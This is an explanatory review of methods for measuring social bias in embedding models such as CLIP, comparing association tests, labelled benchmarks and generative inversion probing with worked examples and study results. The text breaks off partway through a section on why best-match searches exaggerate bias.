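# Generative probing and benchmark testing as measures of social bias in embedding models

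## What embedding models are and three ways to measure their bias

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text or an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that items with related content get similar lists. Search engines, photo classifiers and image generators can work with these lists in place of words and pixels. The models learn from huge quantities of text and pictures from the internet, and they pick up whatever regularities help with the training task, including stereotypes about social groups. Researchers have been measuring those stereotypes since about 2016, first in embeddings of single words and later in CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI published in 2021 and that many image generators have used as a component. They use three main methods, which may not all measure the same thing.

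The prompt "a nurse" is neutral, meaning that it names a role without naming a gender or an ethnicity. An association test checks whether the embedding of "nurse" lies closer to embeddings of women than to embeddings of men. *Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) reports that in one well-studied set of word embeddings, "nurse" has a similarity of 0.441 to "woman" and 0.255 to "man". A labelled benchmark would use photographs of nurses with a record of each person's gender, and test whether the model matches the men's photographs to the word "nurse" as well as it matches the women's. In a similar test of CLIP by Kuchlous and colleagues, images of male medical staff got a match score 0.061 lower than images of female staff for "nurse", and 0.02 higher for "doctor". Generative probing creates images from an embedding. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini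 and colleagues (2024) generated 100 images from CLIP's embedding of "A nurse in the pediatric ward", and a second CLIP model classified all 100 as showing a woman.

The results all point the same way, but this is less impressive than it looks because any credible method should find this stereotype. The numbers are hard to compare because one is a gap of 0.186 in similarity, another is a gap of 0.061 in a match score, and the third is a count of 100 images out of 100. None of them measures how often a man appears when somebody types "a nurse" into an image generator, which is what a user would want to know. Measuring that requires running the generators. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, made 100 portraits of nurses for each of five wordings with each of six generators, and got no men in 3,000 pictures. An earlier comparison of four generators, *Evaluating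 and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), found 91.5% women.

### Embeddings, CLIP and image generators

A CLIP embedding is a list of 512 or 768 numbers, depending on the version, according to *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025). The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. They multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 for arrows with the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Judging bias requires the difference between two cosines from the same model, because a single cosine is little evidence of bias. In the word embeddings above, "person" has a similarity of 0.534 to "man", which is higher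 than the similarity between "nurse" and "woman", but "person" is not a strongly male word, since its similarity to "woman" is 0.547.

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce embeddings in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs, so every image has one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the false ones. This objective doesn't refer to gender, but if captions with the word "nurse" mostly accompany pictures of women, placing the embedding of "nurse" near those of pictures of women helps to find the right caption, so training will favour it.

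The shared space also lets CLIP classify images without further training. A user writes out the possible labels ("a photo of a nurse", "a photo of a doctor"), the text encoder turns each into an embedding, and an image gets the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its own. The label embeddings act as the classifier's weights (*Generative Models*, 2026). Labelled benchmarks for CLIP mostly rely on this method.

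An image generator needs more parts. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that became the basis of Stable Diffusion. A text encoder first turns the prompt into embeddings. A second network, the denoiser, then starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. The prompt's embeddings enter the denoiser at several of its layers, so the words relevant to each region of the picture can influence it. The denoiser works on a compressed version of the image, which a last network expands into pixels. The original Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, which has 123 million parameters, compared with about 860 million in the denoiser, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

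Bias can therefore enter at more than one place. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), describes how each part can contribute. The text encoder may already associate "doctor" with men. The denoiser learns from its own collection of images and may exaggerate the imbalances there, and the compression may lose details that were rare in training, such as particular skin tones. A test of CLIP's embeddings can detect bias only in the text encoder.

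The usual association test and Stable Diffusion use different outputs of CLIP's text encoder. The encoder produces one embedding for every word or word fragment in the prompt. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains that CLIP compares images with only the embedding at the end-of-text marker, after a further transformation. Stable Diffusion's denoiser uses the whole sequence. This difference may not matter much, but it is a reason not to assume that a bias score for one output applies to the other.

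### What goes in and what comes out

An association test takes four sets of words or images. Two represent social groups, such as women's faces and men's faces, and two represent opposed attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The model turns them all into embeddings, and the researcher measures whether one group lies closer to one set of attributes than the other group does. The result is an effect size, the difference between mean associations divided by their standard deviation, which puts tests with different stimuli on one scale. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) report this effect size in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data*. For single occupations, *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the occupation's mean similarity to male faces minus its mean similarity to female faces. Either version is quick and needs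 no pictures of people doing the jobs. The main weakness is that results depend on the choice of stimuli. In *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, a review of bias measures for language technology, van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) point out that the classic word test sometimes gives contradictory results for word lists with nearly the same meaning.

A labelled benchmark consists of a task and a dataset that records each person's group. The model produces a label or a ranking for each item, and the researcher reports a gap between groups in accuracy, in error rates, or in how often their members receive a particular label. WinoBias, described by van der Wal and colleagues, is a comparable test for text. Each of its sentences mentions two occupations, such as secretary and physician, and contains a pronoun such as "him" or "her". The model has to work out which of the two people the pronoun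 refers to, and the score is the difference in performance between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that reverse it. A gap in accuracy has a plain meaning, unlike a difference of cosines. But a benchmark can reveal only gaps in the tasks and between the groups that its makers included.

Generative probing produces images or text from an embedding, usually that of a neutral prompt. One method, inversion, searches for an image whose embedding matches the original. Another is to train a decoder, a separate network that turns embeddings back into images or text. Studies normally report the result as a share, such as the percentage of images that show a man.

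A person or a program has to classify each image, though, and any errors affect the share. Vandewiele and colleagues sorted their 15,000 pictures by hand. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, a study of four Stable Diffusion generations, used a face-analysis program that agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 images. Kazemi and colleagues used another CLIP model. If that model also associates nurses with women, it might label an indistinct figure in scrubs a woman because of the scrubs. When they added "male" to the nurse prompt as a control, the same classifier labelled all 100 images as men. This shows that it doesn't label every nurse a woman, but not how it labels figures whose gender is unclear.

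### Bias in the embeddings and bias in what people use

Intrinsic bias is bias in the embeddings themselves. Downstream bias, often called "extrinsic" in the literature, is bias in the output of a system built on the embedding model. The similarity of "nurse" to "woman" is an example of intrinsic bias, and the 3,000 female nurses are an example of downstream bias.

Generative probing tests the model rather than a product, although the pictures it yields are easily mistaken for a product's output. CLIP does not normally generate anything, and Kazemi and colleagues say that the biases they found may not appear in its ordinary use. A labelled benchmark can come close to testing a product, depending on how the product uses the model. If a company sorts photographs with CLIP, a benchmark of photo classification comes close to a test of the product. If CLIP only supplies the text encoder for an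 image generator, both the benchmark and inversion use an image encoder that the generator does not use for an ordinary text prompt.

Researchers test embedding models as well as the products built on them because one model goes into many products, some not yet built. Van der Wal and colleagues argue that knowing a model's internal bias lets researchers form expectations about its behaviour in a new setting, but that they must then check those expectations. For years, much of the field did not check them. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) describes the link between intrinsic measures and bias in applications as assumed but not confirmed.

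### What counts as harm

A system can cause harm by how it depicts people. The depiction may be skewed, as when none of the nurses are men, or demeaning, as in an example from Smith and colleagues' survey where the prompt "a person stealing" produces people with dark skin. The survey also cites user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group really is.

Whether a depiction is skewed depends on what it is compared with. About 87% of registered nurses in the United States are women, according to the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown use. Compared with that figure, 91.5% is slightly high, while a generator that draws only women leaves out the roughly one nurse in eight who is a man. Compared with an equal split, both are heavily skewed. Smith and colleagues find both comparisons in use, and choosing between them is a question of values rather than measurement.

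A system can also serve one group worse than another. Van der Wal and colleagues mention speech recognition that has trouble with speakers of minority dialects; an image generator that makes poorer pictures of one group would be a similar case. Systems can also contribute to unfair decisions, for instance by matching job seekers to vacancies in a way that disadvantages ethnic minorities. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) discuss software that selected American patients for extra help. It used the cost of patients' care to estimate their need for it, although Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs. Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black.

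Not every difference between groups is a harm. Van der Wal and colleagues note that a system that detects heart disease may have to take a patient's sex into account. This is one reason a gap in an embedding is not by itself a harm.

### How to tell whether a measure is any good

No one can directly observe a model's bias. Van der Wal and colleagues compare it to intelligence, which psychologists study through tests that are imperfect proxies. Psychology and the social sciences have long had ways of checking such tests, and Jacobs and Wallach brought these methods to the study of fairness in computing.

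A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when applied again to something that has not changed. For example, a statistical model of teaching quality scored a New York teacher at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Bias measures can also give different results when the wording changes. Gupta and Brown tried five neutral phrasings for each occupation, and in the newest generator they tested, the share of men had an average standard deviation of 13 percentage points across phrasings. With only 20 images per phrasing, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to about 11 points, so the effect of wording is probably smaller than 13 points.

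Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of the same thing agree. Jacobs and Wallach describe a teacher who got a low score from a model of teacher effectiveness despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents, which is evidence against the score. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two measures can share a flaw. For example, two forecasts of reoffending can agree because both treat arrests as a record of crimes. An association test on CLIP and an inversion of CLIP that uses CLIP as the classifier could similarly agree because both rely on CLIP.

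Predictive validity is how well a measure predicts something outside itself. Height, for example, predicts weight imperfectly but usefully. For an embedding model, the outcome of interest is downstream harm, such as the share of men an image generator draws for each occupation.

Researchers usually express such agreement as a correlation coefficient between −1 and 1. Pearson's coefficient shows how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line. Spearman's shows how similarly the two measures rank the items, regardless of the distances between them. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) uses Spearman's to compare cosine similarities with people's ratings of how similar two words are, which is sensible because cosines and ratings have no common unit. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 between the gender associations of 62 occupations in word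 embeddings and the proportions of men and women in those jobs in the United Kingdom. The two tend to match, but many occupations depart from the trend. If 0.57 is a Pearson coefficient, its square, 0.32, is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for.

What a correlation shows also depends on its data points. A correlation across occupations shows whether a measure can detect, within one model, that nurses come out more female than surgeons. Showing that the measure can identify the more biased of two models requires a correlation across models. Even a high correlation does not mean that the levels match, because two measures can rank every job identically while one puts nurses at 60% women and the other at 100%.

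There are three questions to answer about association tests, labelled benchmarks and generative probing. Do they give consistent results when researchers apply them to the same models? Does each one measure social bias, as intended, rather than the choice of words, the quirks of a classifier or the general quality of the model? Which of them, if any, predicts harm in the systems that people use?

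## Association tests: 26 tests on 131 CLIP models

The association test began as a test of people, the Implicit Association Test, which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues published in 1998. Participants sort words into categories as fast as they can. In one round, they give the same response to flowers and pleasant words, and a different response to insects and unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings switch. People are much faster when flowers go with pleasant words, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely a person links the two ideas. With 32 participants, Greenwald's team found an effect size of 1.35, where 0.8 counts as large.

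Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, measured associations between words by the cosine similarity of their embeddings instead of by people's reaction times. The final version appeared in *Science* in 2017, and researchers usually call the test WEAT, for Word Embedding Association Test. The team looked up the psychologists' lists of 25 flowers, 25 insects, 25 pleasant words and 25 unpleasant words in GloVe, a set of word embeddings trained on web text. Flowers were closer than insects to the pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. The effect size was 1.53 for musical instruments against weapons (1.66 in people) and 1.41 for European American names against African American names (1.17 in people).

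The effect sizes for people and embeddings are not comparable, though they look alike. As Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn, the effect size for people depends on how much participants differ from one another, while the effect size for an embedding depends on how much the words differ. The flower test is useful mainly as a control. Nearly everyone agrees that flowers are nicer than insects, so a method that missed this preference would be no good for finding more contentious ones.

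They also ran the test on names from a hiring experiment in which two economists sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the candidate's name. Résumés with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer than those with African American names. In GloVe, the European American names were closer to pleasant words than the African American names were, with an effect size of 1.50 using one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 using a newer, shorter list. This is suggestive, but the comparison assumes that closeness to pleasant words can serve as a proxy for an interview offer.

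GloVe gives each word one fixed embedding, but newer models embed whole sentences. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), Chandler May and colleagues therefore put each word into a sentence chosen to add little meaning, such as "This is the word flower". They found many significant effects and some odd ones, and suspected that the sentences were less neutral to the models than intended. They cautioned that the results might not hold beyond the words and sentences they tested. In 2021 Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan adapted the test to images, using photographs instead of words. CLIP can embed both, so a CLIP test can also mix them, for instance by comparing photographs of people with pleasant and unpleasant words.

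### What the effect size measures

All these versions use the same formula, in which X and Y stand for the two groups and A and B for the two sets of attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each item w in X or Y first gets an association score:

s(w) = (mean cosine between w and the items in A) − (mean cosine between w and the items in B)

The effect size d then compares the two groups:

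d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose that X and Y contain two photographs each. The photographs in X have association scores of 0.04 and 0.02, and those in Y have 0.00 and −0.02. The group means are 0.03 and −0.01, so the difference is 0.04. The sample standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.026, and dividing gives a d of about 1.55. (The population version of the standard deviation would give 1.79, and with that version d can never exceed 2.)

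If all four scores are halved, the difference between the means falls to 0.02, but the standard deviation also halves, so d is still 1.55. Dividing the scores by a thousand would also leave d unchanged. If the scores were instead 0.10 and −0.02 for X and 0.06 and −0.06 for Y, the difference between the means would again be 0.04, but d would be only about 0.55 because the groups overlap. So d measures how cleanly the two groups separate, not how far apart they are. It can be large even when the difference in cosines is too small to affect anything a user would notice.

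The effect size also measures only relative association. Adding 0.10 to all four scores in the first example would put every photograph closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, but d would stay at 1.55. A high score for "young people are more pleasant than old people" therefore doesn't mean the model links old people with unpleasantness.

### Does the word test overstate bias?

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) argues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, partly because of word frequency. Older methods such as GloVe choose vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors reflects how often the words occur together. If the training text links a word equally strongly to "pleasant" and "unpleasant", its dot products with the two should be equal. WEAT compares cosines, however, which divide the dot product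 by the vectors' lengths, and frequent words tend to have longer vectors, so the cosines can differ. For example, suppose a neutral word's vector has length 4 and its dot product with each of two attribute words is 4. If the attribute words' vectors have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.25 and 0.20, and the neutral word appears to favour the rarer attribute word.

The paper accepts that this matters little for pairs like "man" and "woman", which are about equally common in most collections of text. It matters more for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, which don't come in matched pairs.

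Their other reason is that a researcher can get almost any result by choosing the attribute words. When they compared "door" with "curtain", "door" came out as more male with "masculine" and "feminine" as the attributes, but more female with "man" and "woman". Both times the effect size was 2, the maximum. When each group contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference between the two words' scores, because the standard deviation is exactly half that difference.

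This example is less damaging than it looks because it depends on having one word in each set. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, a d of 1.50 is possible only if most flowers score higher than most insects. The "highly significant" door results also depend on the single-word sets. WEAT's p-value is the share of possible regroupings of the target words that would give a larger gap than the real grouping. Two words allow only two groupings, so the p-value is either 0 or 0.5. The example still shows why a result from one short list deserves little trust.

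The frequency argument is harder to dismiss for word embeddings, but "overestimates" may be too strong a word. Unequal lengths can create an association for a neutral word, but they could equally hide part of a real one.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also provide evidence that the stereotypes are not just an artefact of WEAT. Their replacement measure multiplies a word's vector by a gender direction, such as the difference between "man" and "woman", without dividing by the word's length. This lets them compare a word's association in the embeddings with its association in the training text. When they trained embeddings on Wikipedia, the average association of 200 randomly chosen neutral words hardly changed, from 0.125 in the text to 0.119 in the embeddings. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. "Nurse" went from 0.190 to 1.047 in the female direction, while "doctor"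 ended up almost neutral, at 0.059 in the female direction.

The proof about frequency covers two methods of making word embeddings, GloVe and skip-gram with negative sampling. It doesn't apply to CLIP, because CLIP's training adjusts cosines directly and the lengths of its vectors play no part. CLIP can still embed rare words poorly if they appeared too seldom in its training data.

A high score may not predict anything. WEAT was originally a way to show that embeddings reproduce human associations. Researchers later used it to predict bias, a shift that *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* calls "a somewhat muddy logical journey".

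### The 131 models

Ghate and colleagues ran the largest set of association tests on CLIP. Their 131 models are the nine that OpenAI released and 122 that other groups trained in the same way, on 26 datasets of 12 million to 5 billion image-caption pairs. The models range from 102 million to 5 billion parameters.

Running 26 tests on each of the 131 models gave 3,406 results. Each test compares how closely two groups are associated with pleasantness. Eight tests are controls that compare flowers with insects or instruments with weapons, eight compare European Americans with African Americans, six compare women with men, and four compare young people with old people. Some tests use only text or only images, and others compare images of the groups with pleasant and unpleasant words, or words for the groups with pleasant and unpleasant images.

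In 78.86% of the 3,406 results, d was positive, meaning that the association had the same direction as the usual human one. These results include 1,048 from the controls. If all the control results were positive, as their high averages roughly suggest, then about 69% of the results for social groups were positive. That is more than half, so the models tend to match the human direction for social groups, but far less reliably than they do for flowers.

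| Comparison | Number of tests | Mean d | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 4 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Instruments and weapons | 4 | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| European Americans and African Americans | 8 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Women and men | 6 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Young people and old people | 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

For the social groups, the standard deviations are larger than the means, so many individual results must have gone against the trend. The average for age is close to zero because the tests disagree. Young people were more strongly associated with pleasantness in tests with text alone, but old people were in tests with photographs of people. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the names standing for old people are rare in the training data, so the models may represent them badly, while a photograph contains more information about a person's age. The race result also depended on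 the materials. On average, photographs of African Americans were closer to pleasant words than photographs of European Americans were, which is the opposite of the usual human result. When the attributes were also images, the association went in the usual direction.

Earlier research had found that people and word embeddings associate pleasant things more with women than with men, so a positive d in the gender tests means that the CLIP model did too. None of the 26 tests concerns jobs, so a model could score zero on all of them and still associate nurses with women.

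### Training data, filters and accuracy

The researchers then used a regression to test which features of a model were associated with higher scores. Training data mattered most. Their baseline was Conceptual 12M, the dataset they expected to produce the least bias, and they estimated how much higher d was for models trained on other data. The largest difference was 0.608, for datasets made with data filtering networks, which are neural networks that select high-quality image-caption pairs from a larger collection. For most of the other dataset families, the difference was between 0.31 and 0.40.

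Neither architecture nor parameter count had a significant effect. Dataset size had a small positive effect (p = 0.037), which was not significant at the 0.01 threshold the researchers used but would be at the more common 0.05.

Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters designed to improve a model's performance tend to increase bias, and that automated filters do so more than simpler rules. The evidence that training data matters is strong, but the ranking of filters is less certain because the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 0.380 to 0.835 for the automated filters and 0.191 to 0.608 for CommonPool, the collection the filters selected from.

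Part of the 0.608 difference may also reflect harmless associations rather than bias, because the regression estimates one effect per family of datasets across all 26 tests, including the eight controls. A filter that keeps only captions that fit their images well could strengthen every association a model learns, including the one between flowers and pleasantness.

The baseline may also score low because its training data, Conceptual 12M, replaces people's names with a generic "person" marker. Ghate and colleagues think this may have reduced bias, which is possible. But eight of the 26 tests represent groups by their names, and a model that has rarely seen names may score low on those tests simply because it doesn't know what the names mean. Photographs and words such as "woman" don't have this problem, so a comparison restricted to tests that use them would be more informative.

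The paper's title states that bias "correlates with downstream performance", meaning accuracy on 35 tasks in which a model classifies or retrieves images. They include recognising everyday objects and detecting eye disease in diabetics. The tasks don't measure whether a model treats groups differently, so the correlations provide no evidence about harm.

The correlations between d and model accuracy provide evidence about what d measures. They were strongest for the controls, between 0.71 and 0.82 for instruments and weapons and between 0.44 and 0.69 for flowers and insects. As one would expect, more accurate models separate these categories more cleanly, so on these tests d partly measures how good the model is. Most of the correlations for social groups were not significant. One race test, with images only, had a correlation of 0.35, and two kinds of gender test had correlations of −0.51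 and −0.27. In those gender tests, the more accurate models were more favourable to men. Ghate and colleagues see a risk that this reinforces stereotypes. But if a model associates women more strongly with pleasantness, a shift towards men brings it closer to equal treatment.

### Changing the words and pictures

Researchers can check the reliability of these tests by swapping in different but equally good examples of pleasant and unpleasant things. Ghate and colleagues ran all their tests twice, first with the attribute words and images from earlier studies and then with new ones that people had rated for pleasantness. The new images were the 25 most pleasant and the 25 most unpleasant from a collection of 900 photographs rated by 822 people.

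The variance of d across all models and tests fell only from 0.62 to 0.59. It fell by 34% in text-only tests, so the old word lists probably added a good deal of noise. The share of results with a d of at least 0.2 in the human direction rose slightly, from 67.88% to 70.23%, and the average results mostly kept their direction.

It is hard to know how reassuring this is. Some of the variance comes from real differences between models and between tests, which better stimuli should not remove. A more direct check of reliability would be to see whether the models that scored highest with the old stimuli also scored highest with the new ones. The average across 131 models could stay stable even if their ranking changed a lot, and the ranking would matter to a company choosing between two models.

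People's ratings of pleasantness also don't guarantee that the pictures are neutral in other respects. Nine of the 25 pleasant images are lakes. The unpleasant ones include fires, rubbish dumps, dead bodies and two Ku Klux Klan rallies. Almost everyone would rate a Klan rally as unpleasant, but it is an awkward choice for a test of racial associations. An image encoder might place it near pictures of white people because the people in it are white, or near pictures of Black people because of the Klan's violence against them, and neither would have much to do with pleasantness.

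### Two encoders, two answers

The text and image encoders of the same CLIP model can differ in their measured associations. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, ran six association tests on each encoder, using words and sentences for the text encoder and images for the image encoder. One test compared men and women on science and the liberal arts. In the text encoder, the effect was large, significant and negative, meaning that men were closer to the liberal arts and women to science, the reverse of the familiar stereotype. In the image encoder, the effect was small, positive and not significant. A test of career and family gave a significant result in the image encoder, with men closer to career, whereas the text encoder's significant results were for science and race.

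The disagreement could come from the stimuli rather than the encoders. Words for science and photographs of science are different stimuli, and association tests are sensitive to stimuli even within one encoder. The two science effects also differ in sign, but only one is clear and the other could be zero, which is weaker evidence of disagreement than two clear effects in opposite directions.

A bias score from one of CLIP's two encoders, text or image, is a poor substitute for a score from the other. This matters for image generators that take only their text encoder from CLIP, and for attempts to remove bias. An earlier method found the entries of the image embedding that carried the most information about gender and deleted the same entries from the text embedding. Zhang and colleagues found that this did not reliably remove the bias, because the two encoders store it in different places.

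### Text embedding models disagree about occupations

Similar inconsistencies appear among models that embed only text. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compared nine of them, including commercial products from Amazon, Cohere and OpenAI, on nearly 60 occupations. It reported how much more strongly each model associated an occupation with "woman" than with "man", and with "girl" than with "boy", as raw differences rather than as d.

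Many of the models agreed on the most familiar cases, associating "nurse" and "homemaker" with women and "captain" and "manager" with men. They disagreed on others, such as "CEO". It was one of the most male occupations for a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but OpenAI's model and Meta's Llama 2 associated it more with women. The Beijing model also had "sheriff" among its most female occupations. That model is a Chinese-language version, so its results for English words may not mean much.

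Even within one model, the direction of a gender association could depend on whether the test used "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl". Cohere's model put "lawyer", "accountant" and "cleaner" closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy". Testing "lawyer" with only one of these pairs would have shown a clear gender association without revealing that the other pair reversed it.

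The models' scores also differed greatly in size. Those from Voyage AI ran from about −0.02 to 0.02, and those from a model developed at the Technical University of Darmstadt ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. Rakivnenko and colleagues infer that some models are much more biased than others. This doesn't follow from the raw differences, because models' cosine similarities span different ranges. If all of a model's cosines lie between 0.7 and 0.8, no two can differ by more than 0.1, however strong the stereotype. Dividing by the standard deviation, as d does, would put the models on one scale but lose the size of the gap.

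Llama 2 gave the strangest results. It associated every occupation on the list more strongly with women, including "construction worker", which had one of its highest scores. Llama 2 is a text generator rather than a purpose-built embedding model, and its embedding of "woman" may be closer to words in general than its embedding of "man" is. That would explain why all its scores are positive, but not why "construction worker" scored so much higher than "cook". Testing neutral words, such as "table" or "river", would show whether Llama 2 has this general lean towards "woman". *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) notes that many studies of word embeddings include no such controls and that their word lists are usually small.

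## Inversion: making CLIP produce an image of "a successful student"

An association test can find only associations involving the attributes that the researcher chose beforehand, and as the results for "lawyer" show, that choice can determine the result. Inversion needs only a prompt, for which a program constructs an image that CLIP matches as closely as possible. The researcher then examines the image. If the prompt is "A successful student in university" and the image shows a man, this reflects an association in CLIP, or possibly a quirk of the search.

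The technique grew out of feature visualisation, a way of finding out what individual neurons in a neural network respond to. A program starts from a meaningless image and changes it step by step until one neuron responds as strongly as possible. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) applied this to CLIP two months after the model's release. One neuron responded to pictures of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. OpenAI's summary of the work also mentions more troubling examples, such as a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and a neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The researchers also looked up the real images in a dataset that made each neuron respond most, which gave them a check on the synthetic ones.

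Examining individual neurons doesn't reveal everything a model has learnt. The OpenAI team noticed that CLIP could often recognise a photo taken in San Francisco, but never found a San Francisco neuron. Kazemi and colleagues start from a prompt instead, so they can study a concept that has no neuron of its own.

### How the search works

The search begins with a square of random noise, 64 pixels wide. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, which stays fixed. The image encoder turns the noise into another embedding, and the program computes the cosine similarity between the two. It then works out, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the similarity, and adjusts all the pixels accordingly. It does this 3,400 times without changing CLIP itself.

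Without further constraints, the search usually produces an unrecognisable image. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) explains that an image can match the target almost perfectly and still look like noise to a person. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high contains 150,528 numbers, while its embedding contains only 512, so a huge number of images share almost the same embedding, and many of them don't look like anything. The program therefore needs some way to favour recognisable images.

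Kazemi and colleagues rely mainly on random alterations. At every step, the program makes several copies of the image, rotates each by up to 30 degrees, shifts it by up to a tenth of its width, rescales it and changes its colours. It also adds noise to about half of them. All the copies must match the prompt. A picture of a student still shows a student after these changes, but a pattern that depends on the exact position of each pixel no longer matches.

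The program also penalises roughness, and it raises the resolution from 64 to 128 pixels at step 900 and to 224 at step 1,800, which lets it settle the broad layout before the details. In symbols, it looks for the image x that maximises

cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − α · TV(x) − β · ‖x‖₁

where V is the image encoder, T the text encoder, p the prompt and A a random alteration. TV(x), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and ‖x‖₁ adds up the absolute pixel values. The constants α and β set the strength of the two penalties. (The paper writes the penalties with a plus sign, but they must lower the score to have the intended effect.)

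### The results for ten prompts

Each search starts from different noise and ends with a different image. Kazemi and colleagues ran 100 searches per prompt on one version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, and had another version, ViT-B/32, label each image as a man or a woman. They repeated this with "female" or "male" added to the prompt. The table shows how many of the 100 images for each prompt were labeled "woman".

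| Prompt | Neutral | "Female" added | "Male" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successful student in university | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| A thief, dangerous person, criminal | 4 | 100 | 1 |
| A person with a low-paying job | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| A person with a high-paying job | 4 | 100 | 1 |
| A nurse in the pediatric ward | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A kindergarten teacher in the colorful classroom | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A midwife in the delivery room | 100 | 100 | 0 |
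| A firefighter at the scene of a blazing fire | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| A construction worker at a bustling construction site | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| A mechanic in the busy auto repair shop | 3 | 100 | 1 |

In the paper's text and table, 98 of the 100 images of "a successful student" were classified as men, but in a figure caption all 100 were. This discrepancy is probably a slip and doesn't affect the argument.

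The differences between 1, 2, 3 and 4 women in 100 are too small to interpret. The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 100 runs from about 0.2% to 7%, and for 4 in 100 from about 1% to 10%. The counts are therefore not evidence that CLIP associates success with men more strongly than it associates crime with them. The intervals also account only for random variation in the starting noise. Each prompt has a single wording, and some wordings include details that could affect the result. For instance, mentioning a "pediatric ward" might produce more women than "a nurse" alone because it involves children.

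The "female" and "male" columns are useful controls. They show that the search doesn't always produce men, because it can produce either gender when the prompt specifies one.

### Is it about success, or about people in general?

The prompts about low and high pay produced almost the same number of men, 97 and 96. The numbers for the successful student and the criminal were also nearly the same. If CLIP associated men with status, the low-paid person should have been a woman more often than the high-paid one. The more natural reading is that CLIP has a male default. When the prompt doesn't specify a gender, the search produces a man unless CLIP strongly associates the job with women.

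The experiment lacked a control prompt, "a person". If that also gave 97 men, then "successful" and "low-paying" would have contributed nothing to the result. There is some reason to suspect this, because CLIP is poor at matching adjectives to nouns. When Kazemi and colleagues inverted "A big dog chasing a small kitten", they got a big kitten chasing a small dog. The two prompts about pay differ by one word, and that word may have little effect on CLIP's output.

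A male default is still a bias, but the usual association test would miss it. Suppose that "a person with a high-paying job" and "a person with a low-paying job" are each 0.02 closer to pictures of men than to pictures of women. The standard effect size is based on the difference between these two leanings, which is 0, so the test finds no bias. Yet a photo search built on this model would favour men for both phrases. The simpler measure for single occupations, similarity to male faces minus similarity to female faces, would detect the default because it doesn't subtract one prompt from another. Inversion is therefore not the only way to find a male default.

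### Why a search for the best match exaggerates

Seven of the ten neutral prompts gave at least 96 men, and the other three gave none. Real occupations are rarely so uniform, and the embeddings probably aren't either. A simple example shows that the search itself produces extreme results.

Suppose every image of a man has a similarity of 0.30 to some prompt, and every image of a woman has a similarity of 0.29. A program that always finds the best match will return a man every time. Suppose another program draws images at random from equal numbers of men and women, with each image's chance proportional to exp(100 × similarity). The odds of drawing a man are exp(30) to exp(29), or about 2.7 to 1, so about 73% of the images will show men. This formula follows CLIP's training, which multiplies each cosine similarity by a scale factor and converts the results into probabilities, as *Visually Guided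 Decoding* (2025) explains. The factor is about 100 in OpenAI's released models.

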